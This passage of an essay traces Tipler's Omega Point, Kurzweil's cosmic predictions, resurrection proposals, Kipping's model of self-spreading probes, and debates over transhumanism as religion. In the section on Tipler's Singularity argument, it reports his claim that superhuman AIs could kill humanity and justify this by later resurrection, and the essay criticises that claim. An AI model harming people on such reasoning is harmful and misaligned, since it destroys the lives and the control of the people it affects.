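More recent observations have made recollapse somewhat less implausible, even if life does not intervene. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, maps the positions of millions of galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe made galaxies slightly more likely to lie a certain distance apart. Astronomers measure how large this distance appears at different periods to work out how fast the universe was expanding.

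In March 2025 the DESI team combined a map of nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars with data on supernovae and the cosmic microwave background. Dark energy that weakens over time fitted the data better than a cosmological constant. The preference ranged from 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on the supernova dataset. Physicists usually require five to claim a discovery. Later that year, the astronomers who had compiled the dataset that gave 4.2 recalibrated it, and the figure fell to 3.2.

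Even if dark energy weakens, the universe could keep expanding forever at a slowing rate. In 2025 the physicists Hoang Nhan Luu, Yu-Cheng Qiu and Henry Tye described a model in which it eventually collapses. In their model, the cosmological constant is slightly negative, but a very light field has so far outweighed it by acting as positive dark energy. As the field fades, the negative constant becomes dominant and the expansion stops. With the values that best fit the data, the universe expands for about another 11 billion years and then collapses, ending roughly 20 billion years from now.

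Even this would not produce Tipler's Omega Point. He needs a closed universe, but a negative constant can make an infinite one collapse too. He also needs life to steer the collapse from everywhere at once, so that no event horizons form. In his 1994 scheme, life takes about 10^19 years to occupy the whole universe, some 500 million times longer than this model allows.

Faster colonisation would not help much. The satellite data show that space is very nearly flat, so if the universe is closed it must be huge. Even if curvature were 1% of the total, more than Tipler's figures allow, the opposite side would be over 400 billion light-years away at today's scale. Light leaving Earth now would cover less than a tenth of that distance before the collapse ended, so life could not get into position to prevent the horizons from forming.

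### Kurzweil's universe wakes up

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted a cosmic future for intelligence that does not depend on the universe recollapsing. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he rejected the common view that intelligence has no bearing on how the universe ends. He wrote that "the fate of the universe is a decision yet to be made", and that intelligence would make that decision when the time came. In his view, this would do more than the universe's mass or a cosmological constant to determine whether the universe ends in a big crunch or expands forever.

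In *The Intelligent Universe*, a talk published by the online magazine Edge, Kurzweil (2002) supported this with the example of asteroids. Large ones have struck the Earth every few tens of millions of years and changed the course of evolution. The next one probably won't hit, because people will see it coming and destroy it. They will do this by using the laws of physics for their own ends, without breaking any of them. Kurzweil expects a far greater intelligence to do the same with the forces that govern the cosmos.

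The example shows that intelligence can redirect a rock using very little energy compared with what the rock would release on impact. No one has found a similarly small intervention that would counter dark energy, which acts everywhere, including beyond the horizon. Unlike Kurzweil, Tipler describes a mechanism, though his proposal has difficulties.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) fits this into a history of six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology and DNA, brains, technology, the merger of human technology with human intelligence, and a final epoch when "the universe wakes up". The fifth epoch begins with the Singularity. In the sixth, intelligence spreads out from Earth and turns what he calls dumb matter into smart matter, which is organised to compute.

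In the 2002 talk, Kurzweil based his timetable on the assumption that computing capacity grows at least a thousandfold every decade, which multiplies it by 10^90 in 300 years. At that rate, computing would fill the solar system in the 22nd century and the whole universe by about 2300. In the 2005 book, he assumed that the growth rate itself increases, and moved the date for filling the universe to before 2200.

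Both dates for filling the universe require intelligence to get around the speed of light, perhaps through wormholes, which are shortcuts through space that physicists have described but never observed. Kurzweil calls this speculation, though he would bet on it. If he is wrong, he says, filling the universe will take billions of years and intelligence will be confined to the part that light can reach. His predictions beyond the solar system therefore depend on a guess about physics, no matter how reliable the trends in computing are.

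Kurzweil is more definite about the upper limit. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated the total energy of the universe from the density of its matter and divided it by Planck's constant, which relates the energy of a system to how fast it can change. This gave about 10^90 calculations per second. Kurzweil estimates that all human brains together perform 10^26, so a universe used entirely for computation would be 10^64 times as powerful.

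Kurzweil also mentions a higher figure, 10^120, from the holographic theory, in which the information in a region depends on the area of its boundary. Chapter 6 of the book gives this as the number of bits the universe could store, but the epilogue lists it alongside 10^90 as though it were also a speed. He doubts that there is enough matter to use so much storage. He writes that, whichever number is right, the Singularity will not reach infinite levels of computation, memory or anything else that can be measured.

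For the universe as it is today, Tipler cites similar upper limits of 10^120 bits from the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker and 10^123 from Roger Penrose. But Tipler's limit rises without end as the universe collapses, while Kurzweil's stays fixed. A computer with finite speed could still perform an infinite number of calculations if the universe lasted forever and the energy never ran out, but its finite memory would fail Tipler's condition that storage must grow without bound.

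Kurzweil sees one way that intelligence could exceed any finite limit, which is to create other universes and move into them. But he admits that the theories of multiple universes he discusses allow no communication between universes beyond passing on their basic laws, so moving into them may be impossible.

Kurzweil is also much vaguer than Tipler about the purpose of all this thinking. Tipler expected the last minds to bring back the dead and love them. In one of the imaginary dialogues in Kurzweil's book, a character asks what the universe will do after it wakes up, and Charles Darwin replies that this is like bacteria asking what humans will do.

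| | Teilhard | Tipler | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion into space | A dead end; minds unite because the Earth confines them | Necessary, so that life can steer the collapse | Follows once intelligence has filled the solar system |
| Limits of computation | No theory of computation | None near the Omega Point | About 10^90 calculations per second in our universe |
| The dead | Christian hope of resurrection, without a technical method | Computers emulate everyone who ever lived | A person's pattern is lost at death unless someone has saved it |
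| God | Already exists and draws evolution onward | The Omega Point itself | An ideal that evolution approaches but never reaches |

### Whom Kurzweil credits

Kurzweil sounds most like Tipler in the section of chapter 6 where he argues that we are probably alone. He begins with the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the share of stars with planets to estimate how many civilisations in the galaxy send radio signals. The equation is inconclusive, because one plausible set of values gives 1,250,000 civilisations and a more cautious set gives 1.25.

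He therefore argues from the speed of technological progress. He projects that a civilisation needs only a century or two after inventing radio to harness all the energy of its star. If there were many civilisations, most of those ahead of us would be ahead by millions of years, and at least some would have filled their surroundings with obvious activity. Some might hide or destroy themselves, but it is unlikely that all of them would. We see no such activity, so he concludes that humanity is probably the most advanced civilisation.

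He admits that this seems unlikely but answers that if we were not in the lead, we would not be here to notice it. This does not follow, because people on a planet that came second could discuss the question too, unless the first civilisation had already taken over their planet or prevented them from evolving.

Twenty-five years earlier, Tipler had drawn the same conclusion from the absence of alien probes, but his name does not appear in this section or its notes. For self-replicating probes, Kurzweil cites Robert Freitas, whom he calls a leading advocate of the idea. Freitas published a design for one in 1980, the year Tipler began his own series of papers. Freitas and the astronomer Seth Shostak checked the book's material on cosmology before publication. Kurzweil thanks both in the acknowledgments, along with Moravec and Max More, but not Tipler. The 2002 talk does not mention Tipler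 either.

The section does mention Tipler's co-author, John Barrow, in connection with an experiment to test whether the speed of light can change, a change that might help intelligence spread faster. Kurzweil does not bring up the final anthropic principle. When he discusses the role of intelligence in the fate of the universe, he cites his own 1999 book and the complexity theorist James Gardner, who suggested that intelligent life creates new universes.

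Kurzweil and Tipler also make opposite assumptions about black holes. Kurzweil considers a well-organised black hole the most powerful computer possible for its size, and he relies on Hawking's 2004 concession to argue that its results could escape. Tipler relied on the position Hawking had abandoned, and his universe must have no event horizons, so it cannot contain such a computer.

Kurzweil may well have known Tipler's theory, since Moravec had discussed it in print in 1998. But Kurzweil credits other people in the passages closest to Tipler's ideas, and the resemblance alone cannot show that he borrowed from Tipler.

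## Resurrection, galactic expansion and the charge of religion, 2006 to 2026

Tipler's three ideas formed a single argument, each depending on the one before. Later writers mostly took up one and left the others.

### Resurrection without the Omega Point

Giulio Prisco, an Italian physicist and transhumanist, kept Tipler's hope of resurrection but not his cosmology. In a 2007 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he proposed "soft Tiplerianism", the view that future technology may be able to bring back the dead by somehow copying them into the future. Prisco had interviewed Tipler in 2002, and he names him as a source along with Teilhard, Kurzweil and Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian philosopher who taught that humanity's common task was to resurrect its ancestors. But Prisco thought Tipler had stretched some analogies much too far, and he preferred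 Deutsch's account of the theory to Tipler's own.

Prisco does not commit to any method. One possibility he mentions is from *The Light of Other Days*, a novel by Arthur C. Clarke and Stephen Baxter in which people look into the past through microscopic wormholes and copy the minds of the dead. This would not require the universe to collapse. Prisco also defends Teilhard, whose scientific errors he compares to Leonardo da Vinci's sketches of aircraft that would never have flown. Leonardo had the right concept, he says, and engineers later made it work. The comparison is too generous, because Leonardo knew from watching birds that flight was possible, while nobody has ever seen a lost mind recovered.

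Tipler's cosmology gave him a reason to think that the future would have enough computing power for everyone, and that light from the past would come back. Prisco gives up that cosmology and claims only that resurrection does not contradict the known laws of physics. This is much easier to defend, but it gives nobody a reason to expect resurrection, and he doesn't pretend that it does. He found the bare possibility "good enough (for me) as a replacement of religion", and wanted transhumanists to adopt the idea because he thought it would attract more people. Sandberg had worried that believers in the Omega Point would stop working on extending life. Prisco answered by treating resurrection as a distant vision and immediate survival as the practical task.

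In 2018 the Russian transhumanist Alexey Turchin and Maxim Chernyakov listed the ways of resurrecting the dead that they considered compatible with current science. The list runs from cryonics, which preserves bodies at very low temperatures, to a superintelligence that simulates all possible people, as in Tipler's second method. A proposal close to Moravec's falls in between, in which people record as much as they can about themselves so that a future AI can reconstruct them.

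Any such record has gaps, which Turchin suggests the AI could fill at random. He relies on parallel worlds to get the right person back, much as Tipler did. If AIs in different worlds make different random choices, everyone who could fit the record will live again in some world. Each world runs only one version, so this takes far less computing than Tipler's method. But if the gaps are large, a widow in any particular world would almost certainly get back a stranger who happens to fit her husband's record.

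Research on emulating living or preserved brains developed independently of Tipler's work. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, which divides the task into scanning brain tissue in fine detail, turning the scans into a model and running the model on a computer. None of these steps depends on Tipler's cosmology or on his argument about identical quantum states. Sandberg knew the Omega Point theory well, having written the long critique of it in the 1990s, so ignorance does not explain why the roadmap makes no use of it.

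### Probes across the universe

Astronomers still discuss Tipler's argument about alien probes, usually naming it after both him and Michael Hart, who argued in 1975 that extraterrestrials do not exist because they are not here. According to *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016), Tipler's major addition to Hart's argument was the use of machines. Hart had mentioned robots in only one sentence, as possible crews for ships carrying frozen zygotes. Tipler also extended the conclusion from our galaxy to the whole universe.

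Tipler never published a calculation for the whole universe that allowed for the expansion of space, which makes distant galaxies harder to reach. The Columbia University astronomer David Kipping (2026) provides a very simple one in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*. He wanted a model with so few assumptions that critics could not dismiss it by attacking one of them. Earlier models were more elaborate. In 2015 S. Jay Olson modelled civilisations that spread through space and convert part of the matter they reach into radiation. Robin Hanson and colleagues (2021) based their model of "grabby aliens" on the theory that intelligence evolves only after several very improbable steps, a theory that other researchers have since challenged.

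Kipping calls a galaxy "infected" once some self-spreading technology, such as von Neumann probes, has left it unable to produce observers like us. The infected share f of all galaxies at time t is

f = 1 − exp[ −λ(t − s) − (4π/3) n λ ∫ χ³ dt′ ]

Here λ is the rate at which a galaxy starts an infection of its own, s is the earliest time at which this can happen, and n is the number of galaxies per unit volume. The integral runs over every possible starting time t′ from s to t. The distance χ is how far an infection that started at t′ has spread by time t, on a scale that stretches with the universe:

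χ = ∫ (u / a) dt″

with the integral running from t′ to t. The speed of the infection is u, and a is the size of the universe relative to today. The first term in the exponent covers infections that begin in the galaxy itself, and the second covers those that arrive from elsewhere. Together they give the average number of infections a galaxy should have had by time t, and the exponential turns this average into the chance of having had at least one.

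The model assumes that galaxies are spread evenly and are all equally likely to start an infection at any time after s. An infection takes over its home galaxy at once, never dies out and spreads in all directions at a constant speed.

Kipping tries two values for s. The first, 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, gives life as long to produce technology as it took on Earth. The second, 7.3 billion years, is more cautious. It adds 2.8 billion years because the oldest rocky planets that astronomers have dated with some confidence formed about 2.8 billion years after the Big Bang. He then calculates how rare infections could be and still have filled half the universe by now.

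| Speed of spread | Earliest start after the Big Bang | Infections needed to fill half the universe |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the speed of light | 7.3 billion years | 1 per 240,000 galaxies |
| A tenth of the speed of light | 4.5 billion years | 1 per million galaxies |
| Close to the speed of light | 4.5 billion years | 1 per billion galaxies |

The numbers are so small because an infection's volume grows with the cube of its speed and travel time. An infection that set out 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang at a tenth of the speed of light would have spread about 1.4 billion light-years in every direction by now, measured at today's scale. A sphere that size contains more than three million galaxies at the density Kipping uses. At ten times the speed, the volume is a thousand times larger. Filling 99.9% of the universe instead of half takes only ten times as many infections, about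 one for every 10^16 stars at the lower speed.

We cannot infer from our existence alone whether almost no galaxies are infected or almost all are. Observers like us can live only in places that no infection has reached, and an infinite universe would contain some such places even if almost all galaxies were infected. Kipping also considers the self-indication assumption, a disputed rule that favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. If civilisations arise in proportion to λ, the number of observers is proportional to λ times the share of galaxies still uninfected. This product is largest when about 63% of galaxies are infected, so on this rule infections would be real and widespread. Kipping does not regard this as settled, because philosophers have not agreed on a theory of such reasoning.

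His result is also narrower than Tipler's claim that other intelligent beings do not exist. The rate λ combines the chance that a technological species arises with the chance that it releases something that never stops spreading. λ could therefore be very low even if many civilisations exist, as long as they never release such a thing. Tipler ruled out this possibility by assuming that almost any motive would be enough to launch probes and that at least one lineage of them would keep expanding.

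Kipping reviews several attempts to avoid that assumption. In 1983 the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman suggested that some civilisations might build machines to hunt down the probes, but Duncan Forgan found in 2019 that such predators would generally not reduce the number of probes much. Other explanations fail if even one civilisation does not choose restraint. That makes Tipler's assumption more plausible, but nobody has shown that such a civilisation ever existed.

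Tipler thought life could survive, and the dead return, only if machines filled the universe. In Kipping's model, the same expansion prevents observers like us from arising in the places the machines reach.

### A Singularity required by physics

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued that human-level AI would probably lead to AI far more intelligent than any human, because each generation of machines could design a better one. He expected this within centuries unless something prevented it, such as a catastrophe or a lack of interest. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses. In his reply to them, *The Singularity*, Chalmers counts Tipler among four who wholeheartedly supported the idea, along with Kurzweil and the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber.

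Tipler (2012) went further than Chalmers, arguing in *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity* that the known laws of physics make the Singularity certain. He repeats his earlier argument that the universe must collapse without event horizons and that only intelligent life can steer it that way. He adds that carbon-based life could not survive so close to the end, so the intelligence that steers the collapse must be artificial.

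Chalmers doubted that most physicists would accept the premises about black holes and collapse. He also objected to the last steps, because intelligent life could be made of something other than carbon without being artificial, and because Tipler has not shown that an AI doing the steering must be more intelligent than humans. Horgan (2024), in *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, quotes Tipler as saying that intelligence must grow without limit if life is to survive, which would answer the second objection if Tipler's cosmology were right. But this need would arise only as the universe approached its end, so Tipler's argument gives no reason to expect a Singularity in this century, or even in the centuries that Chalmers had in mind.

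Tipler argues that the Singularity is good because no life of any kind can survive without it. He also argues that an ethical system is built into science and rationality, which makes the usual distinction between facts and values "nonsense", and that this system will prevent AIs from destroying humanity even if they want to. The claim about survival, even if true, shows only that the Singularity is good for whatever life is left at the end, which might all be machines.

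The second part conflicts with the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) argues, with some caveats, that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it ultimately wants. An AI might understand ethics perfectly, including the reasons humans give for not killing each other, and still pursue other goals. To rule this out, Tipler would have to show that understanding a moral truth is enough to make any rational agent act on it. Philosophers have argued about this for centuries, and physics does not settle it.

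Tipler had earlier looked to economics for a way to join facts and values. His *Popular Articles* lists a January 2007 essay on the subject that uses Coase's theorem, which states that people who can bargain at no cost will reach an efficient result no matter who holds the rights at the start. The theorem offers little protection against a superintelligence, because it assumes that each side respects the other's rights. Chalmers made a similar point about Hanson's proposal to manage relations with advanced AI through legal contracts, writing that humans may have too little to offer and that the machines may have little reason to obey human law.

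Tipler has remained optimistic about AI. *AI's Will Save Us All* (Tipler, 2015) begins with the prediction that the Sun will one day swallow the Earth. Tipler says humans are not adapted to living anywhere else, so AIs and human "downloads", which he considers basically the same organism, will colonise space instead. In the 2024 interview with Horgan, he says he and Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2030.

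Horgan asked Tipler whether he was worried that AI might destroy us. Tipler replied that superhuman AIs could exterminate humanity if they wished. This seems to be a retreat from 2012, when he said their ethics would stop them even if they wished to. He was still not worried, because AIs would know that they could resurrect us, and so would see killing us as "putting us on ice until they've sorted things out". He added that anyone who kills a person has a moral duty to resurrect them if they can.

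This again assumes that the AIs will do their duty. Also, if being able to undo a death makes killing acceptable, then every murder in history was acceptable, because on Tipler's theory the Omega Point will bring back all the victims. Few people who believe in an afterlife draw that conclusion.

### Whether it amounts to a religion

Tipler calls his theory physics, but scholars of religion have found familiar religious ideas in it. DeLashmutt (2006), in *A Better Life Through Information Technology?*, treats Moravec, Tipler and Kurzweil as examples of a single "techno-theology", his term for a system that rests religious hopes, such as overcoming death, on technology. All three reduce a person to a pattern that a machine can run and expect technology to solve the problem of mortality.

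DeLashmutt also notes differences among the three. Moravec thinks people need new bodies because a "Stone Age brain" cannot keep up with modern life. Kurzweil expects the breakthrough so soon that he has published advice on diet and exercise for those who want to live to see it. Only Tipler argues that individual immortality requires putting the universe itself to use.

As a Christian theologian, DeLashmutt objects that all three merely postpone death, whereas Christianity teaches that Christ has defeated it. This is a fair criticism of plans to live longer in a universe with finite resources, but it fits Tipler poorly, because he promises infinite experience and expects to bring back people who are already dead. Pannenberg, the theologian whose questions Tipler had tried to answer, was more open to the theory. DeLashmutt quotes him as saying in 1997 that Christians do not need computers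 to hope for resurrection, but that life in the universe may develop as Tipler describes.

DeLashmutt compares ideas without trying to show who took them from whom. Steinhart, however, says that Barrow and Tipler developed Teilhard's Omega Point theory, that many transhumanists then took up their ideas, and that many transhumanists work within Teilhard's scheme without knowing where it came from.

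For the second step, Steinhart cites *Last Flesh* (1998), by the Canadian poet Christopher Dewdney, and two books by Moravec, but no specific passages. Moravec's later book supports him, since by then Moravec was discussing Barrow and Tipler's cosmology. The earlier one, *Mind Children*, is much weaker evidence because its proposals do not need an Omega Point.

Steinhart's evidence for linking Kurzweil to Teilhard is the resemblance between their ideas. He quotes Kurzweil's remark that evolution moves toward our idea of God without ever reaching it, and he says that Teilhard's stages of evolution closely resemble Kurzweil's six epochs. But Steinhart explains that he divided Teilhard's stages to match Kurzweil's. He lists four stages that Teilhard observed: stars, planets, living things and intelligence. Unlike Kurzweil's epochs, this list gives stars and planets their own stages and has no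 stage for technology.

Kurzweil's Singularity begins the merger of humans and machines. But on Steinhart's reading, Teilhard's equivalent comes after that merger, when minds leave matter behind, and Teilhard identified it with the second coming of Christ.

The claim that transhumanists are unaware of their debt is hard to test, because a lack of citations would be consistent with it. Steinhart points out that Bostrom's detailed 2005 history of transhumanism mentions Teilhard only once and in passing. He treats this as neglect, but it could also mean that Teilhard had little influence on the movement. Chalmers gives another reason for doubt. Steinhart also wrote an article on the Singularity and theology for the 2012 symposium, and Chalmers observed that very few of the theological works it discusses are about machines that design ever better machines. That process is central to Chalmers's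 own argument for the Singularity.

In *Virtual Immortality* (2021), Oliver Krüger, a scholar of religion at the University of Fribourg, places Tipler, Moravec and Kurzweil in a longer history of religious and philosophical ideas about progress and immortality. All three grew up in cultures shaped by Christianity and faith in progress, and that shared background can explain why their ideas are similar even if none of them borrowed from the others.

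Many transhumanists reply that sharing themes with religion does not make their view a religion. In the *Transhumanist FAQ* (2003), Bostrom accepts that transhumanism may give people some of what they look for in religion, such as a sense of purpose. But he says transhumanists rely on science and human effort rather than supernatural help. Prisco goes further and offers soft Tiplerianism as a substitute for religion, though he wants it without dogma and describes resurrection as only a possibility.

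This is a reasonable reply, because people have wanted to escape death for as long as they have known about it, and medicine shares that aim without being a religion. How people respond to evidence against their hopes matters more. Deutsch gave up the Omega Point because the universe's expansion is accelerating, while Tipler looked for a new mechanism to save it.

Horgan, a science journalist, had dismissed the theory in *The End of Science* as "ironic science", speculation that nobody can test. Tipler replied in 2024 that the theory follows from the known laws of physics and makes testable predictions. He said that the investor Peter Thiel had paid for an apparatus to test his claim about the radiation left over from the early universe, and that every observation so far had shown the signal he expected. But he repeated his argument from black holes without mentioning that Hawking had changed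 his mind twenty years earlier.
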